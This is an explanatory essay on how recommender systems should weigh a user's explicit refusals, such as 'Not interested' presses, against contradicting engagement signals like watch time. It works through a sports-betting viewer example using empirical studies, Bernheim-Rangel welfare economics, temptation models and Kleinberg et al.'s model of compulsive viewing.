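# When an explicit user refusal should override engagement signals in learned preference models

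## What counts as a refusal, and how can behavior contradict it?

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and products people see online, learn mostly from behavior, such as how long someone watches, what they click and whether they come back. Platforms also give people ways to refuse, such as a "Not interested" button or a block, and chatbot users can refuse in ordinary sentences ("don't bring this up again"). Sometimes a person's behavior contradicts their refusal, and the system has to follow one or combine the two.

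Suppose someone on TikTok watches a sports-betting video to the end, presses "Not interested", and then does the same with the next nineteen betting videos. TikTok now has twenty complete views and twenty refusals from one person about one subject. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) programmed TikTok accounts to behave this way and found that refused content can return once an account stops refusing and goes back to watching.

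Those accounts followed a script, so they are no evidence that real people act like this. Logs from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, are better evidence. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato et al., 2025) examined a month of them from spring 2022. About 29% of users pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" at least once. Among those users, the share of a video that people watched had the same distribution for flagged and unflagged videos, so watch time alone could not have identified the rejected ones. Many views in both groups lasted almost no time, so the match shows that some people sit through videos they reject, but not that people sit through everything they reject. Refusals were also scarce. The average user in this group watched 7,417 videos in the month, and over 95% of the group flagged fewer than one in a hundred.

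### From feedback to a prediction

Engineers train a learned preference model on people's feedback or behavior to predict what they want. In a feed, the model takes numerical descriptions of the user and each candidate video and produces a score, such as expected watch time. The system then shows the videos with the highest scores. If the model learns only from watch time, each of the twenty betting videos counts as a success.

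Chatbot developers often use comparisons instead. A person sees two answers and picks one, and a model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, gives the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model. If the two answers have scores a and b, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

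Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The formula assumes that every item has a single underlying strength and that choices reflect it with some noise. Suppose an engineer turned the betting viewer's views and presses into comparisons between betting and cooking videos, and betting won half of them. The best-fitting scores would be equal, just as they would be for someone who did not care either way.

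Engineers divide feedback into explicit and implicit. Explicit feedback is a preference that a person expresses directly, such as by rating an item or pressing "Not interested". Implicit feedback is ordinary use, such as watching or clicking, from which a system infers a preference. Engagement signals are behaviors that a system treats as signs of interest, and most are implicit.

Economists have long distinguished revealed preferences, which an observer infers from a person's choices, from stated preferences, which the person reports when asked. Neither is fully reliable. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people choose with limited time and knowledge, and that their answers to questions can be dishonest or can shift with the wording.

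The distinction between implicit and explicit feedback does not match the one between revealed and stated preferences. Watching is implicit feedback and, if it shows any preference, a revealed one. Pressing "Not interested" is explicit feedback, but it is also a choice, because it takes effort and the person expects it to change what comes next, which is not true of most survey answers. The betting case is therefore a conflict between two actions, not only between words and actions. Welfare economists have a formal treatment of choices that conflict in this way.

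Readers' behavior can differ from their stated interests without contradicting a refusal. For example, a reader who leaves politics off a list of interests and later clicks on a political story has not refused politics. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the declared interests of 698 news readers with their clicks. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their declared interests, but shuffling the declared interests among readers still produced a match for 62%. The overlap between all of a reader's declared interests and the categories they mostly read was low, averaging 0.23 on a scale where 1 means identical sets.

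### Scope and strength

An explicit refusal is a deliberate act that tells a system to stop or reduce something. Its scope is what it covers (one item, a source, a topic or a kind of interaction) and how long it lasts. Platforms' help pages describe a wide range of scopes. The entries below come from Meta's *User Control*, Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* and TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025).

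| Refusal | Scope | Effect the platform describes |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" (Facebook, Instagram, Threads) | One recommended post | Recommendation systems take the feedback into account |
| X on a post (Facebook) | One post and others like it | Hides the post; trains the system to deliver fewer similar ones |
| "Don't recommend channel" (YouTube) | A source | For channels the user does not want in recommendations |
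| Mute or snooze an account (Meta's apps) | A source | Hides its posts while the user goes on following it |
| Manage Topics (TikTok) | A topic | Changes how often the topic appears; never removes it entirely |
| Keyword filter (TikTok) | A topic, by its vocabulary | Restricts videos that contain the word |
| "Dear Algo" request (Threads) | A topic, in the user's own words | Adjusts the feed for three days |
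| Snooze suggested posts (Meta's apps) | All suggested posts | Lasts 30 days |
| Restrict (Meta's apps) | Some kinds of interaction with an account | Stops notifications of its comments; hides when the user is online |
| Block (Meta's apps) | Nearly all interaction with an account | The account cannot find the user's profile, see their content or message them |
| Report (Meta's apps) | An item or an account | Sends it for review against the platform's rules |

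These signals are harder to rank by strength. A skip is the weakest, because it looks the same whether the person disliked the video or had reached their bus stop. "Not interested" is deliberate but mild, muting is stronger, and blocking is close to total. A report doesn't fit well on this scale, because the person is alleging that something breaks the rules, which is a claim about what anyone should see. They may or may not also care about their own feed. When a user tells a chatbot to stop, by typing or speaking, the refusal is as strong as its wording, and the user decides what it covers, whereas a button's scope is set by the designer.

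The betting viewer used a button that applies to one video at a time. A keyword filter on "parlay" would have come much closer to refusing the topic itself. Twenty presses in a row suggest that the viewer objects to sports betting as a topic, but the system is inferring this, since the viewer never said it.

### What people mean by the button

In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) asked users what they were trying to do when they gave such signals. Between December 2022 and April 2023, they interviewed 34 people in Mandarin for 40 to 60 minutes each. Most were aged 18 to 25, and most used Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), the content-sharing app Xiaohongshu, or both. The researchers drew categories from the transcripts, compared them with the literature on feedback, and then recorded which behaviors went with which purposes.

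They identified six explicit behaviors and two groups of implicit ones. Nine behaviors were "intentional implicit" feedback, ordinary actions that people took to steer the feed, such as swiping quickly past a video or searching for a new subject. Another 13 were "unintentional implicit" feedback, actions that people took without thinking about the algorithm, such as sharing a post with a friend. The same action can belong to either group. The platform records a swipe in both cases, and only the user knows whether it was meant to steer the feed.

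"Not interested" was the most common explicit behavior, used by 21 of the 34 participants. Only two blocked and three reported, and they reserved these actions for content that provoked a strong reaction. Reasons for pressing "Not interested" varied widely. Some participants did not care about the subject, and others objected to advertising or poor quality. One liked fashion but not every style. Another pressed the button on posts that were too similar, hoping to see more niche material. A third saved it for recommendations she "deeply detested" and swiped past the rest.

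Some people did not mark posts for reasons unrelated to their own taste. One participant worried that if many users marked a post, it might not reach those who needed it. Another thought that dull posts still showed "facets of the real world" and did not deserve the mark. The lack of a mark is therefore weak evidence that someone was happy with what they saw.

The most useful result for the betting case is that explicit feedback and unintentional implicit behavior mostly served different purposes. Of the 35 instances in which participants connected explicit feedback with a purpose, 31 were about shaping the feed. For unintentional implicit behavior, the most common purpose was just consuming content, in 63 of 105 instances. These are self-reports from a small, young sample that the researchers recruited partly through participants' own contacts, so the proportions may not hold for other users.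 It is still plausible that people press the button and watch for different purposes, and a watch-time log doesn't record that difference.

### Four explanations of the conflict

Impulse is the first explanation that comes to mind when someone refuses sports betting videos but keeps watching them. The person would rather not see the videos but cannot look away once one starts. Psychologists often distinguish between a fast, automatic System 1 and a slower, reflective System 2. On that account, the watching comes from System 1 and the refusal from System 2. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, found something similar among 20 Americans aged 18 to 24, who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers deliberately excluded respondents who showed no such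 gap, so the study doesn't show how common it is.

Franklin and colleagues caution against assuming that the reflective preference is the real one. Some people feel that their true preferences come out in the emotional parts of their lives, and a weak wish to be a different sort of person should not automatically override a strong desire. For example, someone might press "Not interested" because they are mildly embarrassed by a hobby they thoroughly enjoy.

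A change of mind would also leave both kinds of signal behind. Someone who has given up betting has a long history of watching and a recent run of refusals. In a more ordinary case, one of Li and colleagues' participants moved on from one anime series to another, and the platform kept flooding her feed with the old one even after she had searched for the new one. The order of events matters a great deal here. Old views followed by new refusals suggest the interest has gone, while an old refusal followed by weeks of willing watching may mean it has come back. The betting viewer alternates between watching and refusing from one minute to the next, which doesn't fit a change of mind well unless the watching is a habit that has outlasted the interest.

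In other cases there may be no conflict, because the system has applied the refusal too broadly. When a YouTube user marks a video "Not interested" and chooses to give a reason, the options include "I don't like the video" and "I've already watched the video". Someone who loved the video could choose the second. The betting viewer may be bored with one tipster, or tired of promotions for betting apps, and still want analysis of the odds. They would then have good reason to watch the next betting video, even if only to see whether it offered that analysis.

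Finally, the user may have watched without being interested. *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (Zhao, Dong and Xu, 2023) describes "noisy watching", the time people spend working out whether they like a video, and duration bias, the tendency to spend longer on longer videos regardless of interest. The time spent deciding can also be unpleasant. In the survey in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024), 59% of respondents felt frustrated after hesitating over a recommendation and then losing interest in it.

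Refusing can itself produce watch time. Some Kuaishou users didn't flag a video the first time they saw it but did the second time. They watched for half a second on average the first time and almost eleven seconds the second, perhaps because they were checking the video before they objected. The buttons for flagging a video also took several taps to reach, and the most common videos ran for only 7 to 12 seconds, so finding the menu could take up much of a video's length. People also watch videos for reasons other than interest. YouTube suggests turning off watch history while researching a school project on a subject that does not interest you.

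A log of complete views and presses fits all of these explanations, and more of the same data will not necessarily separate them. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that nobody can infer both what a person prefers and how rational they are from observed behavior without adding a normative assumption. A person who watches betting videos because they want them can look exactly like one who does not want them but keeps giving in. Timing helps distinguish some of the other explanations, as does asking the person what they meant.

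### What does the refusal show, and must the platform follow it?

The explanations concern what a refusal shows about a person's preferences, not whether the person is entitled to have the platform follow it. A swipe may be excellent evidence of dislike even if the person swiped without thinking and so wasn't asking for anything. Conversely, a person may block a former partner because they know they would read every post. The platform could predict that interest correctly, but it would still be wrong to show the posts.

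A refusal overrides engagement when the system follows it for everything it covers until the person withdraws it, regardless of what their engagement predicts. Existing rules and products meet this standard to different degrees. In its guidelines on protecting minors online, the European Commission (2025) tells platforms to prioritize explicit signals over engagement, permanently remove reported content and blocked accounts from a minor's recommendations, and make similar material less visible. TikTok's Manage Topics setting, available to both teenagers and adults, only changes how often a topic appears.

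## What does welfare economics say when a person's choices conflict?

Welfare economics studies whether a change leaves people better or worse off, usually by looking at what they choose. If someone would pick a salad over a sandwich, economists conclude that the salad is better for that person, without having to measure happiness or decide what a good life contains. This method depends on people choosing consistently, and often they don't. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a field experiment in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose just after lunch, even for the same delivery time. An employer who wanted to order the right snack for a worker would have two conflicting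 answers to go on.

A platform is in much the same position as that employer. It picks the next video for the viewer, and the betting viewer's past choices conflict.

### Building a ranking from conflicting choices

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a method for cases where a person's choices conflict. They gave the original version in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008). In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim changed the method's philosophical basis but kept most of its formal structure.

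The method starts with a record of what the person picks from a set of available options, X, in a decision frame, f. Bernheim calls this record the choice mapping and writes it C(X, f). A decision frame is a condition that affects the choice without affecting how good the options are. In the snack experiment, the hour at which a worker fills in the order is a frame.

For the betting viewer, let a be another betting video and b a cooking video. While a betting video is playing, the viewer could swipe on to something else but stays. With the feedback menu open, the same viewer presses "Not interested", which asks TikTok for something other than betting. So

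C({a, b}, video playing) = a

C({a, b}, menu open) = b.

Treating both acts as choices between a and b simplifies them, because staying concerns the video on the screen and pressing concerns later videos. It is close enough to show how the method works.

It isn't always obvious whether something belongs to the frame or to the option. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if a planner made the choice instead. A red car is still red when a planner picks it, so color belongs to the option. The moment at which the person chose no longer applies when a planner chooses, so it belongs to the frame. The open menu is also a frame by this test, since the viewer has closed it by the time TikTok picks the next video. A viewer's mood may not be a frame. Someone who enjoys betting videos on match days and finds them dull the rest of the week faces options whose value has changed, so those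 choices don't conflict.

The analyst then decides which choices merit deference, and these choices form the welfare-relevant domain. The analyst needs evidence that other people can inspect to exclude a choice, and can't exclude it for disliking what the person chose.

Finally, the analyst ranks the options using only the choices in the domain. Option x ranks above y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim and Rangel call P* the unambiguous choice relation. It often leaves pairs unranked. Bernheim gives the example of a man with two football tickets whose lowest selling price changes with the frame but always falls between $50 and $60. The analyst can conclude that using the tickets is worth between $50 and $60 to him, and does not try to find an exact figure.

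P* can never contain a cycle, however erratic the person's choices are. Suppose it ranked betting above cooking, cooking above football, and football above betting. If all three were offered, the viewer couldn't choose cooking because betting is available, football because cooking is available, or betting because football is available. This contradicts the assumption that people choose something from any set they face. Because P* has no cycles, every finite set of options contains at least one that no other option beats.

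Bernheim also proves that P* is the only ranking with three properties. It has no cycles, it ranks x above y if the person never picks y over x, and it never treats an option as improvable within a set if the person picked it from that set in a choice the analyst accepted. The last property matters most in practice, because an analyst who believes a choice was a mistake must exclude it when defining the domain, rather than accept it and overrule it later.

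### Why a button press differs from a survey answer

C(X, f) can record both pressing the button and watching the videos, because both are choices with consequences. If the button works, pressing it removes betting videos that the viewer would otherwise have seen.

Answering a survey has no such consequence. A respondent who ticks "I don't want to see betting content" will usually see the same feed the next day. Bernheim accepts that answering is a kind of choice, but only a choice of words, and he thinks people's motives for choosing their words are murky. His more basic reason for preferring choices is that a person making one has to weigh everything that matters to them, as a planner acting for them must. Someone answering a question may leave out a good deal, because they are only weighing things up to answer that question. In one of his examples, a woman at a party says that she would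 be happier with wine than soda, but takes the soda because she has to drive home. A planner who relied on her remark about happiness would give her the wine.

Reports of happiness have other weaknesses. Bernheim cites research on colostomy patients, who rate themselves about as happy as everyone else but will often pay large sums to reverse the procedure. In pilot surveys he ran with Jim Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale of 1 to 7, although low ratings of past happiness were common. People seemed more willing to admit past sadness than current sadness.

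He uses these reports to help predict what people would choose in situations where nobody has observed a well-informed choice. An analyst then needn't decide whether "happiness" or "life satisfaction" is the right thing to ask about, because both answers can go into the same statistical prediction, along with anything else that improves it. A platform could survey users on whether an hour of scrolling was time well spent, and use their answers to help predict whether they would choose that hour again if they knew how it would go.

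Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, give self-reports a little more weight. They agree that what people say usually has little consequence for them, but they think it would be odd to infer what someone wants without considering what that person says. A record of cigarette purchases alone would not show that about 70% of American smokers in a survey they cite said they wanted to quit, or that 41% had stopped for at least a day in the past year while trying to.

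The advice to trust what people do over what they say therefore doesn't help with the betting viewer, because watching and pressing the button are both things the viewer did. This assumes that the viewer expects the button to do something. Someone who thinks it does nothing and presses it to vent frustration is much closer to a survey respondent. The same person might press more carefully, or less often, if each press visibly removed something from the feed.

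### Which of the two choices counts?

If watching and pressing both belong in the welfare-relevant domain, P* leaves betting and cooking unranked, because the viewer chose cooking from the menu but stayed for the betting videos. P* can still rank other pairs. If the same viewer swipes away from every cryptocurrency advert and flags the ones that reappear, both betting and cooking may rank above those adverts, in which case replacing the adverts with either would be an improvement.

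Counting the choices doesn't resolve the conflict. In the running example the count is twenty against twenty, but on a real platform watching would nearly always have the higher count, since even the Kuaishou users who flagged videos seldom did so. Bernheim and Rangel give two reasons for not following the majority. First, the number of choices on each side depends on how the analyst divides up the situations, which can be done in many ways. Second, a person may choose best in a rare situation, as when someone usually misunderstands their options and only occasionally sees a clear explanation. A feed records a view every few seconds whether or not the viewer is thinking about what they want from it, so a large number of views shows mainly that the viewer spent a long time there.

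Bernheim and Rangel also reject ranking the refusal above the watching on the grounds that it is a choice about future choices. Suppose someone plans on Monday to skip a treat on Tuesday, then eats it on Tuesday. Asking them on Sunday which decision should stand doesn't settle the conflict, because Sunday's choice is made at a distance, just as Monday's was, and whether people choose better at a distance is the point in dispute. A further choice about Sunday's choice would raise the same problem. The refusal therefore needs a justification beyond being reflective to take priority over the watching.

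Evidence that a person misunderstood a choice can justify disregarding it. Bernheim calls this characterization failure, which means choosing based on an understanding of the options or their consequences that is inconsistent with the information one has. In his example, a woman chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside earlier but has forgotten what she saw, and she takes the yellow box because she thinks it holds bananas. Her choice is a mistake only if she would have taken the red box after another look, since she may prefer pears to apples anyway. The analyst must show both that she misunderstood the options and that she would otherwise have chosen differently, but doesn't need to know her preferences in advance to show either.

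Suppose the betting videos open with match footage and show the odds only in the last few seconds. The viewer stays for the goals and presses "Not interested" when the tipster appears. If the viewer had enough information to recognize the format but failed to, and would have swiped on had they recognized it, the watching is excluded from the domain. The press is then the only choice left, so cooking ranks above betting and the refusal prevails. Such a failure is more plausible for the first few videos than for the twentieth.

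A viewer might also forget that watching a video to the end brings more like it. Finishing the video would then be a good choice for that one video, but poor evidence that the viewer wants a feed full of similar ones. Li and colleagues' interviews suggest this is common.

The same test can exclude the refusal. Someone may take "Not interested" to mean "skip this one" and not know that it affects later recommendations. Or, like one of Li and colleagues' participants, they may press it hoping for more niche videos on the same subject. If the betting viewer misread the button in either way, and would not have pressed it knowing that it reduced betting videos in general, the test excludes the press, and betting ranks above cooking based on what the viewer watched.

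Regret alone isn't enough to show a mistake. "I wish I hadn't watched that" may only mean that the viewer sees things differently now, and there is no neutral reason to prefer the later view. "I thought it was going to be the highlights" is much better evidence because it identifies what the viewer got wrong. An analyst can also test people's understanding directly. Bernheim describes an experiment with two investments that pay about the same, $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days and a plain promise of $24 in 15 days. If someone values them differently and also fails a test on compound interest, there is a good case for ignoring their valuation of the first and keeping their valuation of the second. A platform could ask users what they think the button does before drawing conclusions from their presses.

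The conflict doesn't prove that either choice was mistaken. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax, and treated purchases made without the tax on the tag as errors. Yet their own survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax, and Bernheim objects that seeing it on the tag may have made people weigh things differently. Similarly, an open menu might remind the betting viewer of worries about money, while a video brings the excitement to mind, and the viewer could understand the options equally well in both cases.

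If the viewer misunderstood both acts, the analyst needs a third situation in which the viewer understands the choice. Bernheim imagines a man who saves nothing for retirement when left alone, but saves 10% of his income after seeing advertisements with happy retirees on cruise ships. Neither choice shows much understanding, so the better guide is what he would do after a neutral adviser had explained the consequences without recommending anything. He would then save 8%, and would choose 10% over nothing if those were the only options, so the advertisements do him some good. The equivalent for a feed might be a screen that shows a typical week with betting videos and one without them, explains how to reverse the decision, and asks which the viewer wants.

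### Where to look for mistakes

Beshears and colleagues list five factors that make people's choices more likely to depart from their real interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing and intertemporal choice. Their evidence comes from savings and investment, but all five factors apply to feeds, and they don't all make the same signal less reliable.

Passive choice means accepting whatever happens if one does nothing. Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that changed how employees joined the retirement plan. Six months after being hired, between 25% and 43% of employees were members when they had to sign up, compared with between 86% and 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. Many employees evidently went along with the default in both cases. On a feed, the current video keeps playing unless the viewer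 acts, so watching is a more passive signal than pressing "Not interested". Not pressing the button is passive too, which is another reason not to assume that viewers who don't press it are content.

Complexity is more of a problem for refusals than for engagement. Beshears and colleagues point to the 8,454 mutual funds registered in the United States at the end of 2005, and to evidence that people put off complicated decisions or avoid the complicated options. A feed has far more videos than that, but it shows them one at a time, and staying or swiping is a simple choice. The controls for refusing content are harder to choose between because they differ in scope, and a viewer who wants less betting could easily pick the wrong one.

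Experience teaches people about some consequences of their choices better than others. In one study that Beshears and colleagues cite, new credit card holders paid four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and being charged a fee cut the chance of paying it again the next month by about a third. People learn quickly when a consequence comes soon after the choice and they can see what caused it. Viewers find out within seconds whether a video is entertaining, and they have had thousands of chances to learn. They get much less feedback about how an evening of watching changes next week's recommendations. They get even less practice with refusals, because they seldom use them and can't easily see which videos a refusal has kept away.

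Third-party marketing mainly weakens watching, rather than the refusal, as evidence of what the viewer wants. Funds that track the S&P 500 charge fees that differ by a factor of about ten, and Beshears and colleagues attribute people's willingness to pay the high ones partly to marketing. Some betting videos are advertisements, and the creators of the rest still gain when people watch to the end. Far fewer people have a commercial interest in persuading the viewer to press "Not interested".

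The last factor is intertemporal choice, where costs and benefits fall at different times. In a numerical example from Beshears and colleagues, an investment costs 4 units of well-being and returns 6 one period later, and the person gives half weight to anything in the future. In advance, the cost counts as 2 and the benefit as 3, so investing looks worthwhile. When the time comes to invest, the cost counts as the full 4 and the benefit still counts as 3, so the person backs out. A viewer who plans to skip a betting video to get an early night, but then watches it, could be weighing the choice in the same way.

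Beshears and colleagues treat this as a reason to doubt that such choices reveal the person's interests. Bernheim is more cautious about treating the plan as the true preference. He notes that many cultures value living in the moment, and suspects that economists who favor the long view are successful workaholics who think everyone should be more like them. He makes an exception for drug addiction, where he and Rangel found neuroscientific evidence that drugs distort the brain's system for predicting rewards from cues. That evidence concerns one mechanism, and Bernheim doesn't extend it to every case of giving in. A similar exception for betting videos would need separate evidence that they distort what viewers expect, since a video can be very hard to resist without misleading anyone about what watching it will be like.

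The five factors work best as a guide to where misunderstandings are likely. They give a platform reason to check whether its users understand the controls and how watching affects their feeds, but they don't show that a particular viewer misunderstood either.

### A consistent preference about what is on offer

So far the two acts have been described as choices between the same options, but they can also be described in a way that makes the viewer entirely consistent. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer modeled people who care about which options are available as well as which one they end up with. Bernheim gives the example of a dieter at a restaurant who cares about the rest of the menu as well as the meal, because turning down tempting dishes is irritating.

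In Gul and Pesendorfer's model each option has two numbers. The first, u, is how good the option would be if it were the only one available. The second, v, is how tempting it is. From any menu, the person takes the option with the highest total of u and v. The value of having that menu is

(highest u + v on the menu) − (highest v on the menu).

Suppose the cooking video has u = 5 and v = 0, and the betting video has u = 2 and v = 4. Offered both, the viewer picks the betting video, because its total of 6 beats 5. The value of that menu is 6 − 4 = 2, while the value of a menu with only the cooking video is 5 − 0 = 5. The viewer would therefore rather not be offered the betting video, but still picks it when it is there. Neither pressing "Not interested" on the betting video nor staying to watch it is a mistake, because the first fits the viewer's preference between menus and the second fits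 their choice from the menu with both videos.

The refusal and the watching don't contradict each other if the refusal concerns what TikTok offers and the watching concerns what the viewer takes. Each option is then a pair consisting of a menu and the thing taken from it. The viewer who presses the button chooses a feed of cooking videos over a mixed feed from which they would take betting. When they stay to watch, they take betting over cooking with the mixed feed already in front of them. P* can be consistent with both choices. A feed without betting ranks above the mixed one unless the viewer also makes the opposite choice, which no amount of watch time from the mixed feed would show, but which they could make by, for example, searching for betting videos or removing a keyword filter.

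This matters because TikTok decides only whether to put a betting video on the viewer's menu, not whether they watch it, and on this account the refusal is the evidence that bears on TikTok's decision. Bernheim makes a related point about a town with one restaurant. An observer can see what a resident orders from each day's menu but never sees them choose between menus, so the orders don't show which menu they would rather have. Similarly, in a feed with no refusal controls, what viewers watch doesn't show what they would rather be offered.

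The model also explains why someone might refuse videos they never watch. If the temptation of the betting video drops from 4 to 2, its total falls to 4, and the viewer now chooses cooking from the mixed menu. But resisting the betting video takes away 2 points, so that menu is worth 5 − 2 = 3, compared with 5 for a feed with cooking alone. A system that learned from watch time would record a successful recommendation of a cooking video but would not measure the two lost points.

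Even here, a refusal may not show what would make a person better off. Bernheim (2008) argues in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that when well-being depends on the menu of options, choices may no longer reveal it. He describes someone who can split a prize equally with a partner or keep all of it, and who splits it to avoid feeling guilty. This person might be happiest if someone else decided that they should keep it all. Offering them the chance to hand over the decision wouldn't reveal this, because handing it over would make them feel just as guilty. Similarly, a viewer could press "Not interested" on betting videos because leaving them in the feed would feel like a decision to gamble, yet be happier if the videos kept appearing. Guilt or temptation that affects choices from a menu can also affect choices between menus.

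The log also looks the same whether the viewer is consistent in this way or wavers between two views of betting. Choices made ahead of time would help distinguish the two. A viewer who sets a keyword filter before the day's first video and leaves it on is acting as the temptation model predicts, while one who turns it on and off all day looks more like someone whose priorities change with the situation.

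### Is there a rational person inside?

The method depends on separating choices that merit deference from choices that don't, and some economists doubt that anyone can do this without deferring to a hypothetical person. Infante and colleagues use the term "preference purification" for attempts to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned without error. They argue that this approach treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, but inattention, bad memory or weak will interferes with acting on them. Economists have much evidence about these failings, but nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

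They make the point with a character called SuperReasoner, who has perfect information, attention, memory and self-control but is otherwise just like an ordinary man named Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health effects of fruit and the pleasure of cake, but there may be no formula that converts the two into a single score. In that case, he can't work out which is better. He still feels Joe's inclination to take whatever is in front, and he could act on it without breaking any rule of logic. So Joe's inconsistency need not be an error, and there may be no hidden preference between cake and fruit for an economist to recover.

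The objection weakens any claim that the betting viewer "really" wants one thing. A SuperReasoner with the viewer's tastes might also enjoy betting videos while they played and want fewer of them when the menu was open. Infante and colleagues do allow economists to adjust inconsistent choices to fit a model, provided they don't claim to have found what the person truly prefers. A ranking system does roughly this kind of adjusting when it turns twenty views and twenty refusals into one score.

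Infante and colleagues place Bernheim and Rangel close to the purifiers, because they too discard suspect choices and rely on whatever stays the same across frames. How well this criticism fits depends on the version of the theory. In 2016 Bernheim denied that people carry "true preferences" in their heads. A person may at once be worried about money, pleased with a glass of wine and annoyed by a mosquito bite, without any overall sense of how these add up. People combine these feelings only when they have to choose or answer a question, and they may combine them differently each time. Bernheim therefore expects some conflicts to remain after every misunderstanding has been removed. His test for a mistake is whether someone got the facts of the choice wrong, which doesn't require an inner agent who knows best.

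Thoma's *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2021) develops this into a fuller defense. She agrees with much of the criticism. If hidden preferences are meant to be real mental states, it is implausible that people act against them whenever they choose inconsistently. If they are only what someone would want under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what the person wants now. She proposes looking instead at the desires that underlie people's preferences. A cafeteria customer who wants food that is tasty, healthy and cheap may have no settled view of how much each quality matters. Choosing cake one day and fruit another can reflect two reasonable ways of balancing the same desires.

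On this view, it makes sense that P* leaves the cake and the fruit unranked. The customer's desires may be too imprecise to determine a ranking, or the evidence of a mistake may be too weak to justify overruling either choice. But if someone never chooses X over Y in any frame, that is good evidence that Y serves their desires better. The betting viewer might want excitement, a bit of rest and not to lose money, and give more weight to excitement while watching and to not losing money while pressing the button. An analyst who insisted on a single ranking would then be claiming more precision than the viewer's desires have.

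Thoma concedes that the approach still permits some paternalism, because an analyst may overrule people who are wrong about how to get what they want. She asks why anyone who defers to people's mistaken views about what is good for them shouldn't also defer to their mistakes about how to get it. Robert Sugden, one of the critics, would stop ranking outcomes by people's interests and instead judge policies by the opportunities they give people.

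Her defense makes the lack of a ranking reasonable, but the platform still has a practical problem. Beshears and colleagues recommend that governments not intervene when the evidence about people's preferences is ambiguous. TikTok can't stay out in that way, because it has to choose what plays next, just as a cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter. If the viewer understood both acts and was choosing between the same options each time, their choices don't show which video would be better for them. The platform then needs another basis for deciding, and one candidate is the viewer's request to stop.

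## When is engagement a poor guide to what a user wants?

The betting viewer's watch time is the main evidence against following their refusals, but how much weight it deserves depends on why they keep watching. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of people who keep watching after they would rather have stopped. They compare such a person to a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would move it. Like the host, the platform in the model tries to make people happy but can only observe what they do.

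### Two decision-makers in one viewer

Kleinberg and colleagues divide the viewer into an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2, names they borrow from psychology but use only as labels. They treat system 2's preferences as the viewer's actual preferences, an assumption that Bernheim's work gives reason to question.

Videos arrive one at a time. As long as system 2 is interested, each video is worth v to it on average. Watching a video also takes time that the viewer could have spent on something else worth W, so the average net gain is v − W. After each video, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further videos are worth nothing to it, so each one is a net loss of W.

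System 1 reacts only to the video on the screen. With probability p, the video appeals to system 1 so much that the viewer goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

The expected length of a session follows from these probabilities. The viewer watches one video, wants a second with probability q, wants a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of videos that system 2 wants is therefore

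1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q).

After system 2 loses interest, the viewer watches one more video with probability p, another with probability p², and so on. This adds

p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p)

unwanted videos. The whole session has an expected length of

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

Each wanted video brings a net gain of v − W and each unwanted one costs W, so the viewer's expected utility is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

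System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all. This decision accounts for the times when system 1 will take over, and the user stays away if the expected utility is negative.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so that system 2 wants five videos on average. If p = 0, the viewer watches those five and gains 5 units of utility. If the platform switches to content with p = 0.75, the viewer watches three more videos that they don't want. The platform records a 60% increase in viewing, from five videos to eight, even though the viewer's utility has fallen from 5 to 2.

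Raising p further makes the session longer, until at p = 5/6 the viewer watches ten videos and gains nothing overall. Beyond that point the viewer stops opening the app, and engagement drops from its highest level to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. A platform that tracked only session length would see steady improvement until the viewer left.

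### Why the same rise can be a gain or a loss

Now suppose that p stays at zero and the platform finds content that holds system 2's interest for longer, raising q from 0.8 to 0.875. The viewer again watches eight videos on average, but wants all of them, and utility is 8 instead of 2. The platform can't distinguish this improvement from the previous change by session length. The developer of a browser plugin that re-ranked the feed purely for the user's benefit would have the same problem if the plugin relied on the same data.

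Moreish content can also be better, so the last column of the table below shows what happens if a video's average value rises with its moreishness. W = 1 and q = 0.8 throughout.

| p | Expected videos per session | Utility if v stays at 2 | Utility if v = 2 + 0.8p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
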